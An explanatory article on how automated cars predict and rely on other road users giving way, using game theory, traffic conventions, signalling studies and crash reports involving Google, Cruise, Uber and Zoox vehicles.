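# Machines that count on others to give way: predicted yielding in driving and among AI agents

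## What does it mean for a machine to count on others giving way?

People on the road constantly make room for one another by slowing to let a car in, waiting at a junction, or moving over on a narrow street. An automated car's software predicts what nearby road users will do over the next few seconds, and it often predicts that someone will slow down. The car may then head for a gap that will exist only if that person does slow down. It needs to count on this to some extent to avoid waiting a very long time in dense traffic, but if it does so too much, it will eventually pull out in front of someone who keeps going.

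In an ordinary highway merge, an automated car comes up the on-ramp at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. In the lane it needs, a driver is approaching from behind at a steady 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h). The automated car takes four seconds to reach the driver's speed, during which the driver gains 16 metres on it. If the car pulls out 30 metres ahead of the driver, the driver doesn't need to brake. If it pulls out 12 metres ahead and the driver holds speed, the driver hits it from behind two seconds later. A driver who starts braking after one second can prevent this by slowing gently, at a little over 1.6 metres per second squared.

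That braking is an accommodation, which is a change in one party's behaviour, such as braking, waiting or moving over, that makes room for another's action. Reliance on accommodation means choosing an action that is safe or successful only if another party accommodates it. Pulling out at 12 metres fits this definition, but pulling out at 30 metres does not. Engineers call the machine whose decision they are analysing the ego agent, so the merging car here is the ego car. The conflict zone is the stretch of road that both parties want and cannot safely use at once. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, point out that two road users can contest such a space without being on a collision course, because one of them often adjusts early. The two road users have to settle who passes first.

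The words "safe or successful" cover two different risks. A car that indicates and waits on the ramp needs another driver to open a gap if it is to succeed, but it loses only time if nobody does. A car that has already crossed the line 12 metres ahead of a faster vehicle needs the other driver to give way if it is to be safe. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, describe the resulting problem in dense traffic, where there may be no sufficient gap. A controller that is too cautious gives way to everyone, including drivers who meant to let it in, and never merges, while one that is too aggressive collides with drivers who meant to carry on.

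### Forecasting, influencing and relying

People often run together three things that a machine can do with another driver's yielding.

A machine can predict that someone will yield anyway. If the driver behind is already slowing for the next exit, for example, the gap will open whatever the ego car does, and the forecast is only about the other driver's plans.

A machine can also act so that someone yields. For example, an automated car can indicate and edge towards the lane line, so that a driver who would otherwise have kept speed lifts off the accelerator. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how strong this effect can be. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and drove up to a four-way intersection with yield signs, while an automated car matched their approach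 speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. Where the right of way (the legal priority of one road user over another) was ambiguous, the never-yielding car went first in 47 of 50 trials, the imitator in 20 of 50 and the always-yielding car in 13 of 49. Having the right of way gave drivers very little protection against the never-yielding car, which still went first in 70 of 74 such trials, compared with 14 of 75 for the always-yielding car.

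Participants wearing headsets were in no physical danger, and the effect may also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), researchers programmed simulated cars to make human drivers slow down, which worked at first, but people passed the automated car more and more often over repeated encounters.

A machine relies on others when its action is safe only if someone yields. A simple test for reliance is whether the two cars would collide if the other driver never noticed the ego car and carried on exactly as before. The simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compare versions of the same lane change, all of which succeed. In one, the car merges with a small gap and the person behind has to brake. In another, it leaves more room, so the person doesn't have to brake hard. In a third, it leaves enough room for the person to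 hold speed, and only this merge requires nothing of them.

A machine can do any of these without the others. The ego car can predict that the exit-bound driver will slow, but still wait until the driver does. It can indicate but stay in its own lane until the gap opens. It can also rely on someone it has done nothing to influence. In 2016, a Google test car struck a bus after its software assumed that the bus driver had seen the car and would brake.

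People also count on others giving way, most readily when they have the right of way themselves. Ljung Aust, Fagerlind and Sagberg examined all 28 fatal intersection crashes in Norway from 2005 to 2007 in *Causation patterns and data collection blind spots for fatal intersection accidents*. Drivers going straight, who more often had the right of way, largely expected turning drivers to yield, and reacted slowly or not at all when one didn't. Speed, alcohol or drugs, or poor training also played a part in 12 of the crashes. Right of way makes the other party more likely to yield, but a plan that ends in a crash if they don't still counts as reliance. The California DMV tells learners in its *California Driver’s Handbook*, "Never assume that other drivers will give you the right-of-way."

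### The game of chicken

When two parties want the same conflict zone, what each should do depends on what the other does. The standard model of this situation in game theory, the mathematics of such choices, is the game of chicken. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each party prefers that the other yield, but if neither yields, both get their worst outcome.

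On an ordinary road, the reward for going first is a little time rather than pride. Here g is what a party gains by going first instead of waiting, L is what it loses in a crash, and waiting has a payoff of zero. Each cell below gives the ego car's payoff, followed by the other driver's.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car yields | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| Ego car goes | g, 0 | −L, −L |

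A party's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other party does. If the other driver yields, the ego car's best response is to go, since g is more than zero. If the other driver goes, the ego car's best response is to yield, since zero is better than a crash. The same holds for the other driver. The two cells in which one party goes and the other yields are therefore stable, because neither party can gain by changing its action alone. In the other two cells, where both yield or both go, either party could gain by doing so.

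The payoffs don't determine which of the two stable outcomes will occur, because they are the same for both cars. An engineer might argue that the ego car should go because any sensible driver will brake rather than crash. But the other driver can reason the same way about the ego car, and if both act on that reasoning, they collide.

The parties could instead choose at random. If each yields with probability L/(L+g), the other is indifferent between going and waiting, so this is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. With g = 1 and L = 1,000, both parties yield in 99.8 per cent of encounters, about one encounter in a million ends in a crash, and each party does no better on average than if it had always waited.

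The zero in the top-left cell is a simplification. In *Coordination*, the economist Sugden (2005) gives the example of two drivers approaching a crossroads. Both do worse if both slow down than if only one does, because they still have to settle who goes first when they arrive. A small negative number in that cell would account for the extra delay without changing the two stable outcomes.

### How an arbitrary difference can settle it

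A difference with no bearing on the payoffs can break the tie. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied animals that dispute a resource, such as a territory. They called a difference between two contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither what each stands to gain nor which would win a fight. In their example, one animal discovered the resource and the other came late. If both animals know which was first, the rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were late" is stable, meaning that in a population that follows it, an individual that behaves differently does worse. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer keeps the resource, is stable too.

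The same reasoning works at a junction. If everyone follows the rule that the first to arrive goes first, a late arrival who goes anyway meets someone who is also going and loses L, while a first arrival who waits gives up g, so neither has a reason to break the rule. The same would be true if everyone followed the rule that the last to arrive goes first. The California DMV teaches that the first to arrive goes first, with ties going to whoever is on the right, and tells drivers entering traffic to yield to those already in the lanes. Modellers use such rules too. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) gives the car that arrives earlier the role of leader, which lets it act more boldly, to match the common traffic rule. A convention is a regular way of settling a recurring conflict, which each party follows because it expects the others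 to. Traffic has many conventions that are not in any statute.

Real differences are seldom completely arbitrary. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real asymmetry had no effect at all on payoffs or fighting ability. On the road, the car that reaches a space first can usually also clear it sooner. Drivers seem to use such cues even without a rule. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), neither driver had the right of way, but the cars' projected positions and relative speed at the start helped predict who would merge first.

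This works only if both parties see the difference and read it the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that escalated fights occur when the contestants have imperfect information about the asymmetry. Two vehicles that reach a junction a fifth of a second apart are in that position. The ego car's sensors may clearly register that it arrived first, while the person in the other vehicle saw a tie or the opposite order. Both then go, even though the rule itself is clear.

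### How sure must the machine be?

A convention makes yielding likely, never certain, so the ego car still has to weigh a probability. Call the probability that the other driver yields p. If the ego car goes, it gains g with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

pg − (1 − p)L.

Waiting gives zero. Going therefore pays only when pg is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

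p > L/(L + g).

With g = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so going is worthwhile only if the other driver is almost certain to yield.

Suppose the machine predicts that p is 0.9995. That is above the threshold, and the expected payoff of going is 0.9995 − 0.5, or about +0.5. But if the true probability is 0.99, the expected payoff is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. An error of less than one percentage point has turned a small expected gain into an expected loss many times larger. The machine predicted that one driver in 2,000 would fail to yield, but the true rate is one in 100, which is 20 times higher.

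An error like this is also hard to notice, because in 99 encounters out of 100 the other driver yields and the ego car saves a few seconds. Someone who watched 50 encounters would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing go wrong.

The figure of 1,000 for L is only an illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measured both delay and collision in seconds, so that a crash was represented by the time a person would give up to avoid it. They had 27 people each walk 20 times across the path of a real automated vehicle, and the walkers' behaviour was best fitted by treating a crash as equivalent to just 3 seconds of delay. In real traffic they would expect the equivalent to be millions of seconds. Their vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second with a passenger ready to cut the power,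 and the walkers may have been avoiding uncomfortable closeness more than injury. If going first saves one second, equating a crash with 3 seconds of delay puts the threshold at 0.75, and equating it with a million seconds puts it at 0.999999. Checking a forecast to that precision would require observing millions of comparable encounters.

The table omits an important option, braking midway. It treats going as a single, irreversible choice, but in real encounters each party watches the other and adjusts over seconds. Sequential Chicken, the model that Soni and Fox tested, allows for some of this by having both parties choose repeatedly between slow and fast as they approach, and they become more likely to yield as they get closer. While the ego car can still stop or steer back into its own lane, another driver's failure to yield delays it and perhaps makes the ride less comfortable. The 0.999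 threshold applies once the ego car can no longer do either, which in the 12-metre merge happens less than two seconds after it pulls out.

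## What went wrong when a self-driving car expected a bus to yield?

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, pulled out from beside the kerb at about 2 mph (3 km/h) and hit the side of a passing bus. The crash injured nobody. Google published what the car's software had predicted, so readers can trace the mistake from forecast to collision. A car moving at 2 mph can stop in well under a metre, so the Lexus could have stopped before hitting the bus almost until the moment of contact.

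### The collision on El Camino Real

Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) is the company's own account of the crash, published when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project. El Camino Real is a boulevard with three lanes each way, and many of its right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic. Human drivers waiting to turn right pull over to the kerb so that cars behind them can pass on the left. Google had begun teaching its cars to do the same several weeks before the crash.

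*Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report that Google also had to file with the California DMV. The Lexus was heading east towards Castro Street. It signalled a right turn on red, moved to the right-hand side of the lane and started to pass the cars waiting to go straight on. It then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. When the light turned green, the cars on its left moved off. The Lexus let a few pass and began to angle back towards the centre of the lane while a bus was approaching from behind. The test driver saw the bus in the left mirror. About three seconds later, the left front of the Lexus hit the right side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph (24 km/h).

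At those speeds, the bus covers about 20 metres in three seconds and the Lexus less than 3 metres. The front of the bus had passed the Lexus by the time they touched. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) describes photographs showing scrapes on both sides of a passenger door on the bus, with the car's radar unit wedged in the door.

### What each party expected

The Lexus had detected the bus. Google wrote that the car predicted the bus would yield "because we were ahead of it". Chris Urmson, who directed the project, gave a different reason at a conference the following month. CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus* reported his explanation that the car had estimated that the bus didn't have enough space to get through, and so would have to stop. This is the argument from the game of chicken that any sensible driver will brake rather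 than crash. It fails if the other driver thinks there is enough space or expects the car to stop.

Urmson also said that the Lexus had started to pull out before the bus began to pass, and that there was "some momentum involved", according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). At 2 mph, momentum can carry the car only a few tens of centimetres. Google's account doesn't explain why the car kept moving once the bus was alongside and plainly hadn't yielded.

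The test driver, whose job was to take the wheel in an emergency, watched the bus in the mirror, made the same prediction as the software and didn't intervene. This suggests that the prediction wasn't bizarre. It also shows that human supervisors can't catch an error they share with the software. Pritchard was still surprised that software Google described as conservative made the move, because the bus was little more than a car length behind the vehicle in front.

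Google could only "imagine" that the bus driver assumed the Lexus would stay put. In video from the bus, the driver's mouth opens in surprise, and the driver then gestures at the car. That reaction fits Google's guess, but it would also fit a driver who hadn't noticed the Lexus at all. It fits less well with a driver who saw the car coming out and refused to let it in.

The layout of the lane may explain why each side seemed to have the right of way. The Lexus was ahead in what was officially a single lane, so the bus should have held back. But traffic was using the lane as two lines, and the Lexus was pulling out into the moving one, which would normally mean waiting for a gap. Robohub's *Why Google's crash is a good thing* likewise says the car had to "merge" back into traffic within its own lane. The car's new habit of keeping close to the kerb only makes sense if drivers treat the lane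 as two lines, but the prediction that the bus would yield to the car ahead makes more sense if they treat it as one.

### What Google's fix repaired

Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", because the crash would not have happened if the Lexus had stayed where it was. The same could be said of the bus, so this reasoning alone can't divide the blame. A better reason to hold Google responsible is that the Lexus moved into the path of a vehicle that was continuing on its way. The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible. No court had ruled on liability, and HeraldNet's *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* noted that one might never do so, because the damage was small.

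Google's engineers simulated the incident and thousands of variations of it. They then changed the software so that the company's cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, Urmson said the team had also added 3,500 new tests.

In terms of the earlier formula, the engineers lowered p, the probability of yielding, for one class of vehicle. Even a small cut can reverse the decision to go, so the car would be more likely to wait the next time a bus came up from behind.

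But the published fix leaves several problems unsolved. Vans and ordinary cars can also fail to yield, and being ahead in a wide lane is no better evidence of priority over a small vehicle than over a bus. A correction for buses also wouldn't fix any general tendency of prediction models to overestimate how likely others are to yield. Google didn't describe any change to what the car does if the other vehicle keeps coming after the car has started to move. Stopping at that point might have prevented this crash, even with the wrong forecast.

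Expecting other drivers not to yield isn't always safer, either. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox predicted that a passenger car would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the other car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles (Carrier Management, 2025). In a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). Google's car had expected the other driver to yield and Zoox's had not, but both acted on a single guess about what the other driver would do.

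Too much caution can also cause crashes. Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017) noted that other drivers had rear-ended Waymo's cars when the cars slowed or stopped unexpectedly, and that Waymo was trying to make its cars drive more like people.

### A left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a Toyota Prius hit a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise as it was turning left in San Francisco. According to Cruise's report to the California DMV, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), the Cruise car began its turn from Geary Boulevard on a green light. The oncoming Prius was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car stopped partway through its turn, and the Prius went straight on and hit the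 rear of its passenger side. People in both cars received treatment for reportedly minor injuries.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise explained that its software had predicted that the Prius would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Cruise car gave way, but it stopped where the Prius would hit it unless the Prius turned. It was relying on the other driver to obey the lane markings, rather than to yield.

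It is unclear why the Prius went straight on. According to the DMV report, it drove straight into the junction from the turn lane. In the recall filing, it "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane" after the Cruise car braked. If the filing is right, the driver could have meant to turn and swerved to avoid the Cruise car, which had stopped in the way.

Police put most of the fault on the Prius driver. Cruise nonetheless stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a signal stopping that traffic) and reduced the area they served. On 6 July it updated the software on all 80 affected vehicles and later determined that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

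Cruise called the recall filing voluntary and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it had agreed to file "in deference to the agency's position". NHTSA disagreed, saying that the law required the filing and that its purpose was "to address a safety defect", according to *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*. NHTSA was therefore willing to treat a wrong prediction as a defect, even though police mainly blamed a speeding driver for the crash.

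### Right of way in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on 24 March 2017, a self-driving Uber test car had priority and another driver failed to yield. Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Safety Driver* recounts the police report. The Uber, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself south at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone, in the rightmost of three lanes, when an oncoming Honda turned left across all three. Traffic in the other southbound lanes hid the two vehicles from each other. The Honda hit the left side of the Volvo, which then struck a traffic-signal pole and two more vehicles and came to rest on its side. Police cited the Honda driver for failing to yield.

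The Honda driver told police that the third lane had looked empty. "I saw a car flying through the intersection, but I couldn't brake fast enough," the driver wrote. The Uber test driver also reported having no time to react.

The light turned yellow as the Volvo entered the junction. The Honda driver and one witness told police that the Volvo seemed to speed up to beat the light, according to Government Technology's *Uber's Arizona Accident Raises Questions on Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But an Uber spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Police* said that the Volvo had held its speed, and that Uber programmed its cars to pass a yellow light at their current speed if they had time to clear the junction.

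Neither Uber nor the police published what the software predicted about turning traffic, or whether it had detected the Honda at all. The software may have made no forecast about that driver. But its plan was safe only if anyone hidden behind the queue stayed there, so the plan relied on others to yield whether or not the software represented them. Mike Demler, a technology analyst quoted in the NZ Herald, asked why the car kept going at nearly the speed limit when it could "see" that traffic in the other lanes had stopped.

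Slowing down would have given the Volvo more options. With one second to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 38 metres to stop from 38 mph, but only about 15 metres from 20 mph. The Volvo had priority, so the Honda driver was legally responsible for waiting, but the driver still couldn't see the Volvo.

### Four ways an expected yield can fail

For another driver to yield, that driver has to see the ego car, understand that it is going first, be able to stop or move over in time, and be willing to do so. The probability of yielding is therefore a product:

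p = P(sees) × P(understands, having seen) × P(able, having understood) × P(willing, being able).

If each of these is 0.99, p is about 0.96. To reach the threshold of 0.999 from the earlier example, each would have to be about 0.99975. A driver can be very reliable in each of these respects and still not be reliable enough for a plan that ends in a crash if they don't yield.

The evidence for each kind of failure differs among the three crashes.

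| | Google, 2016 | Cruise, 2022 | Uber, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the car | Possible; the bus driver looked surprised | Unknown | Supported; the Honda driver thought the lane was empty |
| Read the situation differently | Likely, but based on Google's guess about the bus driver | Supported on the machine's side; it predicted a turn that never came | No separate evidence; the mistake was about what was there |
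| Could not stop in time | Not established | Possible, given the Prius's speed | Supported by the Honda driver's statement |
| Chose not to yield | Possible, but surprise counts against it | Possible; the Prius driver's reasons are unknown | No evidence |

The Honda driver didn't see the Volvo until there was no room left to stop. In the San Francisco crash, speed may also have left drivers too little room. On the same assumptions about braking, a car needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 mph and 20 metres from 25 mph, so a driver going 40 mph had to realise that the Cruise car was stopping while it was still about twice as far away.

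The distinction also shows a gap in Google's fix. A bus driver might yield less often because a car close to the side of the bus is hard to see, because a bus full of standing passengers can't brake sharply, or because the driver has a timetable to keep. Google didn't say which reason it meant. Indicating earlier might help with the first, but would do little about the other two.

### How often does this happen?

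Three crashes can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Cruise told NHTSA that it knew of only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. One incident is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because Cruise reported the figure as a result of the crash and decided what counted as "such" an incident.

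To learn how often relying on others fails, one would have to count the encounters in which the software's plan needed someone else to make room, and how often they did. Dividing by the number of turns would also be wrong because many left turns involve no oncoming car.

Near misses can help because they are far more common than crashes. *ODI Resume* (2024), NHTSA's summary on closing a later investigation into Cruise, reports 7,632 occasions when the company's software braked hard and 10 crashes to which its vehicles contributed. But NHTSA selected the braking events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Some were presumably good responses to real danger, so the total isn't a count of wrong forecasts.

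Crash totals sorted by who hit whom can also mislead. In its *Vehicle Automation Report* on a later fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end collisions. The other drivers may have been careless, or the test cars may have braked unexpectedly. Some test cars might also have pulled out and counted on the driver behind to slow down. If the 12-metre merge ended in a crash, it would be counted the same way, because the driver behind would hit the automated car.

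## What unwritten rules and signals tell drivers who goes first?

To give way to another car, drivers have to understand that it is going first. Traffic law settles the order at many junctions, but drivers also rely on unwritten habits and on how other vehicles move. People learn both over years of driving. An automated car has only what its engineers and training data provide, and it also has to move in ways that people can understand.

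### Why people keep to a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic definition in *Convention* (1969). A regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have preferred if the others had followed it instead. Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the left in Britain is an example, because British drivers would prefer to drive on the right if everyone else did.

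Priority at a junction fits Lewis's account less neatly, because he also required people to have roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and each driver at a crossroads would rather go first. Sugden explained how a convention can arise anyway in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986).

The earlier game of chicken, in which going is the better choice only if the other driver yields more than about 99.9 per cent of the time, can illustrate how a priority rule emerges. Suppose that drivers have no rule and yield at almost exactly that rate, until a few start to defer slightly more to vehicles from the right. Others now yield to a driver coming from the right in 99.95 per cent of encounters, and to a driver coming from the left in 99.85 per cent. Drivers coming from the right therefore do better by going, and those coming from the left do better by waiting.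 As drivers act on this, the difference grows until everyone gives priority to vehicles from the right. If the first few had deferred more to vehicles from the left, the opposite rule would have emerged.

No driver could detect a difference of one encounter in a thousand, so the calculation explains only why a bias grows once drivers have noticed it. Real habits probably start from something easier to see, such as a wide road meeting a narrow one.

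In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions, which serve the interests of the people who follow them, from social norms, which often go against those interests. People prefer to follow a social norm provided that enough others follow it and enough others think they ought to. Letting a car out of a side road into a slow queue looks like a social norm, because the driver who does it loses a place and gains nothing at the time. In the focus groups for *Sharing social space with strangers*, participants described courtesy on the road as a mutual responsibility. They also talked about "giving the wave" to acknowledge courtesy, and about how they respond to people who break the rules.

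If people yield only on such conditions, a driver who ignores the habit can't count on it for long. Where two lanes merge into one, for example, drivers from each side take turns. Each driver lets one car in and expects the next driver to do the same. An automated car that takes its turn and then closes the gap ahead benefits from the habit, but gives the people around it a reason to think the habit is breaking down. A single car could do this for a long time, because drivers rarely meet it twice and nearly everyone else still takes turns. But people can recognise a large fleet of identical cars, and they have little reason to keep making room for those cars if the cars never do the same.

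### The rules that drivers follow in practice

Some informal rules contradict the law. In Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, a driver waiting to turn left at traffic lights will often turn as soon as the light goes green, and the first oncoming driver, who has the right of way, holds back to allow it. This "Pittsburgh left" works when both drivers are locals. If the oncoming driver is a visitor who sets off on green, the two cars could collide in the junction. An automated car that followed the written rule when turning left would cause a milder problem, because an oncoming local driver might wait for it to turn while it waited for them to pass.

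Where a lane ends, German law requires alternate merging, the turn-taking described above. Elsewhere it may be only a custom, and some drivers reject it because they joined the queue early and think that anyone who drives to the end of the emptier lane is pushing in.

In a survey published in 2005, Björklund and Åberg measured how such habits affect yielding when a formal rule also applies. They asked 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74 how often they would yield in ten hypothetical crossing situations. None of the crossings had a major road, so the law always required drivers to yield to traffic from the right. The answers did depend on the other car's direction, but respondents were also less willing to yield to a car from a narrower road, and more willing to yield to one that kept its speed than to one that slowed down.

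The drivers also fell into distinct groups. One reported rarely yielding, another reported always yielding, a third mostly kept to the right-hand rule, and a fourth varied from junction to junction. A car that relies on the average rate of yielding will be too cautious with some drivers and far too bold with others, and it usually can't identify a driver's group in advance.

Survey answers may not match how people drive. Björklund (2005) added a small field study, partly to check the self-reports, and concluded that drivers do use informal rules based on road design and on what others are doing (*Driver Interaction*). De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues watched two similar four-way junctions in Belgium for 30 hours each in late 2011 (*Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*). One had yield signs on the quieter road, while the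 other had no signs, so drivers there had to yield to traffic from the right. Drivers broke the priority rule in 15 of 182 encounters (8 per cent) at the junction with signs and in 54 of 201 (27 per cent) at the one without.

Most of the violations at the unsigned junction favoured drivers on the busier road, which carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. People treated it as the main road, although it had no such status in law. The published counts imply that drivers on the quieter road lost their priority in 46 of the 115 encounters in which they had it (40 per cent), compared with 8 of 86 (9 per cent) for drivers on the busier road. At the junction with yield signs, the odds of a violation were 4.6 times as high when the driver who should have waited arrived first.

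At the unsigned junction, drivers with priority were most likely to lose it when they had stopped completely. Some of them may have been letting the other car go, so losing priority did not necessarily mean nearly crashing. Still, software that predicted yielding from the written rule alone would have been badly wrong about this junction. Drivers on the quieter road who had priority went first only 60 per cent of the time, far below the 99.9 per cent required in the game of chicken.

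Signs make the order clearer, but they also change how people drive. At the signed junction, 155 of 182 drivers on the priority road looked neither left nor right. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite an overview of 14 studies in which converting right-hand junctions to signed ones reduced injury crashes by only about 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that drivers who know they have priority go faster, which offsets the benefit. Signs also don't guarantee that people yield. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, which gives preliminary results from field studies at 25 Swedish cycle crossings, reports that 30 per cent of motorists failed to yield to cyclists even where signs and markings told them to.

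Sometimes the written rules don't settle who goes first. *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (Strelau and Deml, 2026) examines one such case, which can arise when three cars arrive together at a T-junction in Germany. The car from the left is going straight on and must yield to the car on its right, which is coming up the stem of the T. The car from the stem is turning left and must yield to the car from the right. The car from the right is also turning left, across the path of the car from the left, and must yield to it. Each car therefore has to wait for another.

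Strelau and Deml showed 140 people videos of this situation from each of the three approaches, and asked 33 of them who had the right of way. Most did not realize that nobody had it. They often gave priority to one of the cars, usually the one from the right, apparently because they had applied one of the two relevant rules and forgotten the other. They were also more likely to give priority to an approach when they were not on it themselves. In Lewis's terms, the drivers lack common knowledge of the rule, so each may be confident about who goes first and still disagree with the others.

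### Signals by movement and signals by hand

When the rules don't settle who goes first, drivers look for signs of what the other person is about to do. Explicit signals, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a blast of the horn, serve only to communicate. Implicit signals are movements that show what a road user intends. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) lists five elements of implicit signals: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users can combine these to make an offer, accept one, or show that they are in a hurry.

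Creeping forward at a junction shows that a driver means to go next, and it also takes up some of the space. Moving towards the edge of the lane before a merge has a similar effect. Braking early shows that the driver means to yield. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 2 metres per second squared starts slowing about 48 metres before it stops, and other people can watch it slow for seven seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it starts only 19 metres away and they have less than three seconds. A person waiting to cross can therefore tell much sooner that the first car is going to stop. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration tells drivers who must give way to slow down in good time, to show clearly that they intend to yield.

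People seem to rely on movement far more than on gestures. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver. No driver sounded the horn, and only two flashed their lights. The observers could record the hands of 475 drivers, of whom 19 (4 per cent) gestured. Drivers communicated mainly by slowing down. At the one zebra crossing, 73 per cent slowed for the pedestrian and 55 per cent stopped.

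The researchers also questioned 144 of the pedestrians after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens reported using no information from the driver. Eye contact is harder to rule out, because the observers couldn't reliably tell when it had happened and dropped it from their list. Lee and colleagues avoided rush hour and chose roads with speed limits of around 50 km/h. They expect gestures to be more common at low speeds and in deadlocks.

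In the Belgian observations, explicit signals were also rare in encounters between cars. Across both junctions, only 10 of 766 drivers used the horn, a hand gesture or their headlights. Eight of those ten had priority at the unsigned junction, so they may have been inviting the other driver to go first, or complaining.

### When the two sides read a signal differently

Lewis treated signals as conventions too, because a signal works only if the sender and the receiver attach the same meaning to it. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) gives the example of flashing headlights, which can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", depending on the local driving culture. If one driver flashes to offer the way and the other thinks the first is claiming it, both wait and lose a few seconds. If the first driver is claiming the way and the other takes the flash as an offer, both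 go. A prediction model trained in one country could assign the signal the wrong meaning in another.

New signals designed for automated cars can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated signals that such a car might use. Participants rated the same combination, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

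Movement is harder to misread completely, because a car that has stopped has left room. But people read movement as a signal even when none was intended. Suppose an automated car with the right of way is approaching a side road at 10 metres per second, and its software briefly mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for half a second, then carries on. It has slowed by only 1.5 metres per second, but a driver waiting in the side road may have taken the braking as an offer to go first and started to pull out. Human drivers also send false signals. De Ceunynck and colleagues note that older drivers tend to go more slowly, which others may mistake for an intention to give way.

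Steady driving can also mislead pedestrians. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a vehicle turning left, nine of them involving automated cars. In several of those nine, the pedestrian slowed down as the car entered the junction, although the car made no sudden movement. The suggested explanation is that the car never visibly slowed, so the pedestrian concluded that it would not yield. The sample is small and nobody asked the pedestrians, but the explanation fits Lee and colleagues' findings on slowing. Smooth driving is pleasant for passengers, but it may remove the cue that pedestrians are waiting for.

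### The halting problem

The best-known observations of these misunderstandings come from "The Halting Problem", a 2023 study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. The researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They closely examined individual sequences to see how each party responded to the other's last move.

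In one video, a self-driving car approaches a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. Just as the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat winds down the window and apologises for the car.

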